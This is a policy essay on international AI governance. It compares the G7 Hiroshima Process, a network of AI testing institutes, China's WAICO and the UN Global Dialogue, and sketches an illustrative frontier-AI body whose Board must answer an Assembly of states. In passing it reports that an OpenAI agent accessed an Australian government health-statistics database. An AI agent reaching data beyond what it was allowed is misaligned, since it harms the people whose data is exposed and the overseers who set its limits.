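The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when Japan held its presidency. The process produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025, companies have been able to fill in an OECD questionnaire about how they apply the code. The published answers are useful to governments that have no AI companies of their own to question. But a company can decline to take part, and no independent auditor checks its answers.

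Other countries can support the Hiroshima AI Process through its Friends Group, which Japan launched in 2024 with about fifty members. They joined after the G7 had settled the principles and the code. Most members of the Inclusive Framework likewise joined the tax deal after its outlines had been settled. Neither the principles nor the code requires the G7 or any company to respond to these countries.

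Some countries join G7 discussions as guests before the outcome is settled. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt throughout the discussions at the 2026 G7 summit, which covered child safety, supply chains and sharing information about AI incidents. Five guests who take part while the G7 is still deliberating may well have more influence than fifty countries that endorse the result afterwards. But guests depend on the host's invitation, and the next host can invite other countries instead.

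### Ten institutes that decide how to test

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Britain's institute, UK AISI (2026), lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. None is from Latin America, and only Kenya is from Africa.

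The network works on methods and makes no binding rules, so its small membership is easier to defend. A discussion among people who run tests would probably gain little from 190 delegations. But the methods still matter to outsiders, because if governments later require a model to pass a test before release, whoever designed the test will have decided much of what counts as safe.

The members also pursue national interests. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said that the preliminary consensus reached in San Diego reflected many of its AI centre's efforts, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is normal for a government agency, but it gives absent states a reason to want a way to be heard.

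Companies and civil society organisations joined the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul. States outside the network have a less direct way to give their views. The American centre has published draft guidance on automated testing and invited public comments, which a foreign ministry could presumably submit. But because the guidance is voluntary, the agency doesn't have the duty to respond to comments that comes with binding regulations.

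### A council in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest of the five and the only one based on a treaty. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the organisation is to uphold "extensive consultation". In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports 29 founding members and eight that joined shortly afterwards. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the United States is not a member.

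On paper, WAICO has a decision-making organ, which the UN Dialogue lacks. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. WAICO says any state can join, and the Council may admit non-member states as observers. SESEC's account does not give the Council's voting rule or say whether every member sits on it. If each member has a seat and a vote, Lesotho and Dominica share in the decisions and are more than consulted. If only a few members decide, the others will need rules like ICANN's, and SESEC mentions none.

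Formal equality would not remove the imbalance between China, which hosts the headquarters and has by far the strongest AI industry of any member, and countries that are joining to get access to the technology. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will bring real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. The organisation's priorities are training and capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. A vote on that programme could be valuable to a poor country, but it would not give that country a say over the release of a new model in California, and probably not in China either.

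| | Who decides | Who is consulted | What triggers an answer | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Nobody; the co-chairs write a summary | All UN members, companies, researchers, civil society | Nothing | No deadline | Nobody |
| UN Scientific Panel | Its 40 members, on the content of their reports | All UN members, through the General Assembly | Nothing, though the Panel briefs the Assembly | Up to two briefings a year | Nobody |
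| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7 governments; companies choose whether to follow the code | The Friends Group and invited guests | Nothing in the principles or code | No deadline | Nobody independent |
| Network of AI institutes | Its ten members | Companies and civil society at some meetings | No duty announced | None announced | No reviewer announced |
| WAICO | Its Council | Observers, if the Council admits them | No duty in SESEC's account | None mentioned | No reviewer mentioned |

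### A forum with no executive to answer it

The Global Dialogue isn't attached to any executive body, whereas at ICANN and in the veto debates governments know whose decision they are discussing. Amending resolution 79/325 to require a reasoned reply within 60 days would therefore achieve little by itself, because the reply would have to come from the co-chairs or the Secretary-General, who don't decide which models companies train or release.

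Companies make those decisions, under whatever laws their governments impose. They make a great many, and seldom wait for a yearly meeting to do so. A state that wanted to object to the release of a particular model would first have to learn about it, then find out whether the company or a regulator made the final decision, and then hope that one of them would listen. Authorities in large markets can make companies listen by regulating the products sold there, but most states don't have that option.

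The governments with the most capable companies have shown little interest in filling the gap. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It also describes a narrow deal on AI incidents between the United States and China. Other UN members may benefit from that deal, but the UN's AI bodies gave them no right to comment on it first.

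AI incidents also affect countries beyond these two. On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia is an American ally and belongs to the network of testing institutes. It could seek an explanation through its own courts, its regulators or its embassy in Washington, but neither the network nor the Dialogue entitled it to one.

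The Security Council could not act over the objections of the United States or China. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, attended the September session and urged governments to cooperate, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Their presence suggests that company leaders will come when governments ask. But they came as invited speakers, and a government that disliked their answers had no way to pursue the matter afterwards.

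### What states asked for in September

At the General Assembly's opening debate that month, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. Many wanted technology, training or investment. Those who spoke about procedure mostly wanted to be involved before the rules were set. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, called for rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had too little part in creating. President Erdoğan of Türkiye went further and asked for a UN convention, a treaty whose text governments would negotiate themselves.

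Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made the most specific argument about who should decide. He told the Security Council that Pakistan took seriously the calls from some researchers and company leaders to slow development of the most capable systems, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few countries set the pace and used restrictions to hold others back, he argued, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he wanted these questions settled in UN forums with universal participation.

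Dar identifies a real conflict of interest. A country that already has frontier systems can agree to slow down and stay ahead, while a country without them could lose access to chips or models under the same agreement, despite having had no part in negotiating it. This supports hearing the states that a restriction would affect while its terms are still open, as the tax negotiations also suggested. Pacing may still be right, because Pakistan would also suffer if an uncontrolled system caused a disaster.

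Finland and Norway made the issue more pressing on 21 September when they launched a call, initially supported by 22 leaders, for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. They also called on governments to explore an international institution. Such an institution might become the executive that the Dialogue lacks. It could also become the gatekeeper that Dar described if its founders settled the rules among themselves and only later invited everyone else to comment.

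Developing countries disagreed with one another. India stressed each nation's right to develop its own models and policies. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any regulation in advance, and Nigeria's vice-president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". In the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, no speaker asks for a deadline, written reasons or a reviewer. Powerful states can therefore easily meet the general demand for a say by offering another chance to speak.

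### Is it worth talking if nobody has to answer?

A large advantage of a forum without binding follow-up is that states allow it to exist. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. Given what Kratsios told the Security Council a year later, it is hard to imagine the United States accepting a duty to answer 190 governments about its companies' models. The veto initiative also passed partly because it required so little of powerful states.

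Binding follow-up could also weaken the texts, because governments that expected to be held to every sentence would probably agree to fewer and vaguer ones. IMF managers similarly seem to have promised less once auditors were counting their promises. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universality gives the UN its legitimacy and also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

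The Dialogue can do some useful things without an executive. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes it as a place to compare, contest and perhaps connect rules that states now make in smaller groups. It identifies access to AI technology as the theme most likely to produce commitments. This is plausible, because a rich country or a company can offer training or computing power without giving up control of anything. The Scientific Panel may also help by giving countries with few experts the same evidence as everyone else, free of charge.

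The case against begins with the United Nations' claim, made to promote the Dialogue before its Geneva session, that "every country has a seat at the table of AI". A diplomat could reasonably reply that the United States and China made their deal on AI incidents outside the Dialogue. If powerful states start citing the Dialogue as proof that they have consulted the world, they will have the cover that Arnstein complained about, and the consulted states will be worse off than if they had stayed away.

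Attending also takes money and staff time from small governments. Under Resolution 79/325, support staff are funded from existing UN resources, but travel for delegates from developing countries depends on voluntary donations. The same few officials may also have to cover the review of the Global Digital Compact, WAICO's meetings and an AI summit that Switzerland is hosting in June 2027. Each extra forum leaves them less time to prepare for the one where they might influence the outcome.

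It is also unclear whether the participants are discussing the same problem. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the Geneva statement of the G77 and China, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all based their approach on human rights law. It also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. Before the first session, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had already urged an "action-orientated" process.

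The Dialogue seems worth keeping for sharing evidence and arranging help, where most participants want roughly the same thing and can act voluntarily. It is poorly suited to influencing decisions about frontier systems, where the states and companies in charge would have to accept limits they may not want. Supporters who say it can do both weaken the case for using it to share evidence and arrange help.

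States will get a chance to change the terms in September 2027, when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact. Under the resolution, the Assembly "may" then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms, but the resolution has no provision for what happens if the Assembly takes no decision. Developing countries could use their majority in the Assembly to demand more of the co-chairs, the Panel and UN officials, but they could not use it to make the United States, China or a company reply.

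## How could a frontier AI body make universal consultation count?

Finland and Norway have asked governments to explore a new AI institution, and its founders could write a duty to respond into its rules from the start. The following design illustrates how they might do it. No government has proposed it, and its numbers are open to argument. A Board of 15 states makes the decisions. Its members build the most capable AI systems or supply the chips and data centres behind them. An Assembly of 150 states, including those 15, can advise the Board but not overrule it.

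Each of the 15 Board members has one vote, so a majority is eight votes, 60 per cent is nine and two-thirds is ten. These thresholds are based on all 15 seats, whoever attends, so a member with a conflict of interest cannot change the result by leaving the room, as a director could have done in the vote on .xxx. A 60 per cent rule would require only one more vote than an ordinary majority, as at ICANN.

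### What published drafts already offer

The fullest set of procedures is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. The treaty's Executive Council would decide by consensus and at first have only two members, the United States and China. Any member state could raise a concern about another's compliance. The state whose compliance was questioned would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

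Members could demand much less from the Council itself. They could recommend amendments, which the Council must consider, but the draft does not require it to reply. When the Council proposes an amendment, it must send every member its reasons and the expected effects, but the amendment takes effect once the Council's own members agree. The Council may also invite states of its choice to join its debates and see secret information, much as G7 hosts choose their guests.

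Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a tentative plan for a group of democracies to build advanced AI together. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Countries outside the project that refrained from training frontier systems would receive a share of the profits and access to some models. But the project's members would decide whether an outside country had complied, and the draft treaty gives that country no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

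Other proposals set broader aims. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for developing countries to have a substantive role in setting agendas, negotiating rules and writing standards. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) weighs universal participation against a smaller group that can reach concrete results, and recommends that governments periodically review the membership criteria. A treaty would also have to state who must answer whom, and by when, to turn these aims into influence.

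### Four kinds of decision

The Board would make at least four kinds of decision, and a single procedure would be too slow for some and too weak for others.

| Decision | What triggers a duty | Answer due | Votes needed to refuse advice | Delay | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation standards | Advice from any 10 states | 60 days | 8 | None | Return an incomplete answer |
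| Capability thresholds | Advice from 90 states | 21 days | 10 | 90 days | Return an incomplete answer once |
| Urgent action on one system | The Board's order, or a request from an affected state | 5 days | 9, to renew an order | None, but the order lapses after 30 days | Read the secret file and report |
| Access and benefits | The Board's yearly plan, or its refusal of one state | 30 days | 10 | The old plan continues | Set aside the refusal of one state |

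Evaluation standards determine how the Board tests a system and what counts as a pass. Here, smaller states can mainly contribute information. For example, a test of whether a model will help someone make a weapon might work well in English but miss the same request in Hausa. The Board, like the planners in Denver, may not know this, so the priority is to make it read and answer the objection. Any ten states can therefore demand an answer, but eight Board votes are enough to reject the objection, because a technical objection should succeed on its merits. The reviewer compares the answer with the objection and sends stock replies like the FAA's back to the Board.

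Somebody has to find such flaws first. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) urges developing countries to create dedicated funds so that their officials, researchers and campaigners can participate fully. In this design, the institution pays for a technical office that works for the Assembly from its own budget, because the poorest members would struggle to fund one. African tax officials gained a lot from a much smaller effort when they prepared common positions before their meetings at the OECD.

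Capability thresholds are the levels of ability at which a developer's duties begin, such as a duty to have a system tested before release. They determine who pays for safety, and badly chosen thresholds could become the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister warned about. They also tend to last, so the Assembly gets its strongest protection on these decisions: a two-thirds threshold, compulsory negotiation and time to object.

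The objection period has a precedent in civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with nearly universal membership and a small governing council. On 2 April 2025, the Council adopted new standards for aeronautical information, which were to take effect on 4 August except for any part that a majority of member states had disapproved by then (ICAO, 2025). This procedure lets experts write detailed rules without a vote by every government. States with frontier AI would probably refuse to let a majority of all members block a rule permanently, so in this design the Assembly can only make the Board negotiate and vote again.

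Urgent action means ordering a developer to pause a training run or withdraw a model. Delay could be disastrous, so the Board acts before consulting states. But states will often want an order that the Board is reluctant to give. If a foreign AI agent breaks into a government's database, as happened to Australia, that government can ask for an order, and the Board must give a reasoned answer within five days. If the Board does nothing, its chair must call a recorded vote.

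Decisions about access and benefits determine who can use the most capable models, rent computing power or receive help with testing. Delaying these decisions would mostly hurt the states that need the help. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national borders, is a useful model. *Section 4. The Authority*, part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, has the Authority's Council recommend rules for sharing the benefits. The Assembly approves the rules or sends them back. If it sends them back, the *1994 Agreement on Part XI* (1994) requires the Council to reconsider them in light of the Assembly's views.

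The Seabed Authority's organs could in principle return such rules to each other indefinitely, while nobody received anything. In the AI body, the Assembly can send the yearly plan back only once, the Board needs ten votes to insist on it, and the old plan continues in the meantime. A state that the Board refuses individually can also appeal. The reviewer can set that refusal aside, because the Board can correct a decision about one state without rewriting a rule for everyone.

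The 1994 agreement also shows that a high rejection threshold strengthens whoever gives the advice, who may not be the consulted states. When the Authority's expert commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can refuse it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. If the Council does not decide in time, normally within 60 days, the plan passes. A similar rule for AI would let a company release a model because the Board was deadlocked, so this design never treats the lack of a decision as approval.

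### The clause on thresholds

The core clause, in plain words, might read:

1. The Board must send the Assembly every proposal to set or change a capability threshold, with its evidence and reasons. The change takes effect after 90 days, or sooner if the Assembly agrees.
2. The Assembly may adopt advice within 40 days. The advice must have 90 votes and must state what the Assembly wants changed, and why.
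3. The Board must answer within 21 days. It must accept the advice, accept part of it or reject it, and respond to each of the Assembly's reasons. The change cannot take effect until it has answered.
4. Before rejecting any part of the advice, the Board must meet the Assembly's negotiators and try to agree on a text.
5. The Board needs ten votes to reject any part of the advice. Without them, it must follow the advice, agree on another text with the negotiators, or drop the change.
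6. Ten states may ask the reviewer, within seven days, whether the answer is complete. The reviewer decides within 14 days and may return the answer once. The Board then has seven days to complete it.
7. The Board must publish its first proposal, the advice, its answer and its votes. A year later it must report what it did and what happened.

If the Board meets its deadlines, the longest possible dispute takes 40 + 21 + 7 + 14 + 7 = 89 days, which fits within the 90-day wait. The last paragraph is based partly on the better register that ICANN lacks. It calls for results because the IMF's auditors could mark an action complete without checking whether it had solved anything.

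The clause works differently when the Assembly wants a threshold that the Board has not proposed. The Board must then hold a recorded vote within 60 days and explain any refusal, but adopting the threshold still takes eight votes. If a refusal took ten votes here too, six Board members and the Assembly could impose new duties on the other nine, and few capable states would join on those terms.

### Ninety days of a dispute

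Suppose developers must submit a system for a three-month evaluation before release if it scores 60 or more on a standard test of hacking skill. After several break-ins by AI agents, nine Board members want to lower the threshold to 50.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Board sends the Assembly its proposal. |
| 12 | The Assembly's technical office reports that a score of 50 would catch many small systems for defending networks, whose developers have no testing institute nearby. |
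| 34 | By 96 votes to 31, the Assembly asks for a two-week evaluation for these systems and free places at testing centres. The Board must answer by day 55. |
| 41 | In negotiations, the Board's majority offers the free places but refuses the two-week evaluation. It cites secret trials in which short evaluations missed dangerous behaviour. |
| 50 | Nine members vote to reject the two-week evaluation, one too few. |
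| 54 | The nine offer a five-week evaluation, which wins over a tenth member. The Board rejects the Assembly's version by ten votes to five, adopts its own, and publishes its answer. |
| 58 | Twelve states complain that they cannot check the secret trials, and that the Board has ignored their question about retesting a system after every update. |
| 71 | The reviewer, who has read the trials, confirms that they support the Board, but returns the answer because it does not deal with updates. |
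| 77 | The Board replies that minor updates need no new evaluation. |
| 90 | The new threshold takes effect. |

The states got free places, a shorter evaluation than the Board had wanted, and a clear rule on updates. The evaluation was cut to five weeks to win a tenth vote. Under ICANN's 60 per cent rule, nine votes would have been enough, and the states might have received only the free places. The 90-day wait probably gave them little leverage, because developers would have needed most of that time to prepare anyway.

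The result also depended on the Board being divided. If 12 members had opposed shorter evaluations, they could have rejected the advice at the first vote, leaving the states to rely only on the negotiations and the reviewer. This is a serious weakness, because the Board's members all have frontier AI or supply it and will often have the same interests. The threshold helps most when members disagree, as they might about testing or exports.

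### When the Board cannot wait

A 90-day wait may be too long because AI develops so fast. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so three months could be a large part of a country's lead. A new danger could also appear and spread in days. The Board therefore needs a way to act without waiting, and there are two ways to hold it accountable afterwards.

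One way is to require an explanation once the emergency permits. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let a state take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes on data centres, to stop the development of superintelligence. The state must publicly explain the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it, at the start or "as soon as security permits". The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. But the draft sets no final deadline for the explanation, and the action does not end if the state fails to explain it.

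The other way is to give the measure a fixed expiry date. Under the same draft, the head of the technical staff could immediately tighten the limits on training AI if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, so those who wanted to keep it would have to win approval by then. But every Council member has a veto, so either the United States or China alone could end a justified restriction by refusing to approve it.

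Finke points out that nobody can dispute whether an expiry date has arrived. But developers who expect a restriction to end can prepare to expand while they wait, and everyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to lobby. A company under a 30-day order would have only a few Board members to persuade.

A combination works better than either rule alone. The Board can issue an urgent order with eight votes, but must publish a summary of its reasons within five days. The order lapses after 30 days unless the Board renews it. Since 150 governments cannot agree on a position in a few days, a standing committee of 20 states, elected by region, advises the Board on the Assembly's behalf. The Board must respond to the committee's advice before renewing the order, and needs nine votes if the committee opposed renewal. Each renewal lasts 30 days and needs a new vote, and the Board must explain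 in its reasons what it has learned since the previous vote.

The threshold for renewal is nine rather than ten because wrongly letting an order lapse is much worse than wrongly renewing it. A lapse may allow a dangerous system to start running again, while a renewal makes a company lose another month. For the same reason, the reviewer can report that an order lacks good reasons but cannot lift it.

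The Board can use the same power during the 90-day wait for a new threshold. In the hacking dispute, it could have applied the stricter score to a particular system at once, while the general rule went through consultation. But it might abuse this power by proposing rules late and then declaring an emergency, as the EU's Council could have done with the 1992 tariff scheme. The reviewer's report should therefore state when the Board first knew of the danger. A Board that had known for six months would have to defend the delay publicly before asking for a renewal.

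### Reasons too dangerous to publish

Some reasons would be dangerous to publish in full. If the Board withdrew a model because people could use it to learn how to make a pathogen more contagious, a full account of the test might include the instructions. Other reasons could reveal a company's trade secrets or the source of a government's intelligence. But if the Board could cite secrecy whenever it liked, it could always avoid its duty to give reasons.

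The UN already has a reviewer who works under such conditions. The Security Council freezes the assets of people and organisations that it links to Al-Qaida or Islamic State, often on the basis of intelligence. After the European Court of Justice objected to the lack of legal protection, the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests to be removed from the sanctions list. According to the United Nations, the Ombudsperson gathers information, speaks to the person concerned, and sends a report and recommendation to a committee of the Council's members, which can overturn the recommendation.

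By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases in this way, granting 71 requests and refusing 31 (Malanjum, 2024, *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*). Lang, in *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law*, found that neither the committee nor the Council had ever overridden a recommendation to remove somebody. This record is striking for a single official without a court's powers, but it is helped greatly by the rule that a recommendation for removal takes effect unless the whole committee agrees to reject it or the Council itself steps in. This high threshold for rejection protects the reviewer's findings, and the AI body would need one too if it wanted its reviewer to do more than report.

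The Ombudsperson's office had 22 standing agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information. Malanjum explains that they settle, before a case with strict deadlines begins, what the Ombudsperson may see and what the report may reveal. The AI body should require such an agreement from every state that joins the Board. The Ombudsperson cannot force governments to hand over evidence, and in the two cases finished that summer, seven states did not respond. The AI Board's reviewer should be able to treat a refusal to share the file as a failure to give reasons.

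Malanjum also pressed for the office to become more independent. In the illustrative design, the Assembly elects three reviewers to single six-year terms, and compulsory contributions from all members pay for them. Board states still control security clearances, so they could block critics by refusing them clearance. To prevent this, Board states must settle clearances when candidates are nominated, before any dispute arises, and at least two of the three reviewers must come from states outside the Board.

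The Board would then give its reasons in three stages. It would publish a short summary within five days, stating the kind of danger, what it had ordered and when it would lift the order. The reviewers would see the full file. The Board would publish the rest after a year unless the reviewers agreed that it was still dangerous. Computer security researchers similarly give a software maker a fixed time, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. This method suits flaws that somebody can fix better than it suits a recipe for a pathogen, and the reviewers might have to keep some files closed for decades.

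### Ninety votes instead of consensus

ICANN's consensus rule lets a single objector deny advice its strongest protection. Under that rule, the Assembly would have little protected advice on AI, because the United States, China and their allies disagree about so much. Requiring 90 of 150 votes solves this problem, because 61 states would have to vote no or stay away to withhold protection.

But powerful states might still block advice by pressuring others. In the hacking dispute, the Assembly's advice had 96 votes, so losing just seven would have left it without the two-thirds protection. A state that controls access to chips or models could probably persuade seven governments. The rule should therefore give some force to advice that falls short of 90 votes. Advice with at least 76 votes, a bare majority, could still oblige the Board to answer and negotiate, though the Board could refuse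 it with eight votes. This is close to the two-tier rule that Denmark and its European partners proposed for ICANN.

A majority can also ignore a minority, so the advice should include any statement by the states that opposed it, and the Board should answer their reasons too. If 90 states wanted cheap access to powerful models and 40 others feared that criminals would misuse them, the Board should respond to both groups. A small state with an unusual problem would then get a reply even if it had few allies.

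### Would the powerful states stay?

The states on the Board could leave, or never join. Finke notes that great powers without technical means of stopping each other's AI development would comply mainly to protect their reputations. An agreement that restricted them too much would make violations more likely.

Concessions can bring many powerful states into a treaty and still fail to win over the one that matters most, as happened with the law of the sea. Industrial countries objected to the treaty's original rules on seabed mining, so governments rewrote them. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) gave universal participation as a reason for the change. It offered the country with the largest economy a place on the 36-member Council and set aside four seats for the biggest investors in seabed mining. A majority within one of the Council's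 voting groups, such as the investors, could block a decision. Many industrial countries then joined, but the United States did not ratify the treaty, despite the offer of a seat.

Forethought argues that the United States would be more likely to accept an international project if other countries had real influence over only a few decisions. The illustrative design partly follows this advice. The Board makes every final decision except on appeals from states it has denied access, and ten of its members can reject any advice about its rules. The United States or China might worry less about the Assembly than about the other 14 Board members, because any eight of them could order that country to stop a training run.

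The treaty drafts avoid this problem by giving the leading states control. Forethought's plan gives the United States a majority of votes, and the draft by Scher and colleagues gives its Council a consensus rule. If the AI body needed a similar concession, it could let the United States and China each veto an urgent order, but require a public debate in the Assembly within five days of any veto. That would weaken the body against the two countries whose companies are most likely to build a dangerous system. The UN veto initiative suggests that the debate would create a useful record but change few votes. Founders should make this concession only if one of the two countries would otherwise stay out.

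A notice period could make leaving less abrupt. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Finke recommends four months, which is about as fast as anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could react if an outsider started catching up. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements, but just long enough for the Assembly to complete one 90-day consultation. Before it leaves, a departing state should have to explain its decision to the Assembly and respond to the Assembly's advice.

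*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes adding continuous public assessments of each country's participation, so that arbitrary withdrawal would damage a country's reputation. This might restrain a government that wants partners for trade and research, but it would have less effect on one that believed its survival was at stake. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, although Finke notes that the UN does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate.

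### Does a good answer excuse a closed Board?

A consultation that works fairly well may make it easier to keep most states off the Board permanently. Lang describes a similar dispute about the Ombudsperson. Critics call the office a fig leaf that helped restore the legitimacy of the sanctions without giving people on the sanctions list a real court. Its defenders answer that the Security Council would never have accepted a court, and that the office provides much of the same protection. Lang considers both views overstated.

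The 71 successful requests freed 66 people and 28 organisations from sanctions, a result that is hard to dismiss as cosmetic, even though the critics have a point about appearances. The AI body could also judge its consultation by whether it changes outcomes. If its register showed after five years that the Board had answered every piece of advice on time but never changed a proposal, the critics would be right. If free testing places and revised thresholds kept appearing in the final texts, consulted states would have gained something they could not get by only observing.

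Two further rules would keep the Board from using consultation as a permanent excuse for excluding states. Every three years, the institution should use published criteria to review which states qualify for the Board, so that a country whose AI industry had grown could claim a seat. At each review, the Assembly should also vote on whether the consultation is still worth its members' time. If 90 states decided that it was not, they could suspend it, and the Board would have to state in every later decision that it had acted without the Assembly's advice. The Board could still make decisions, but it could no longer claim to speak for the states it had excluded.
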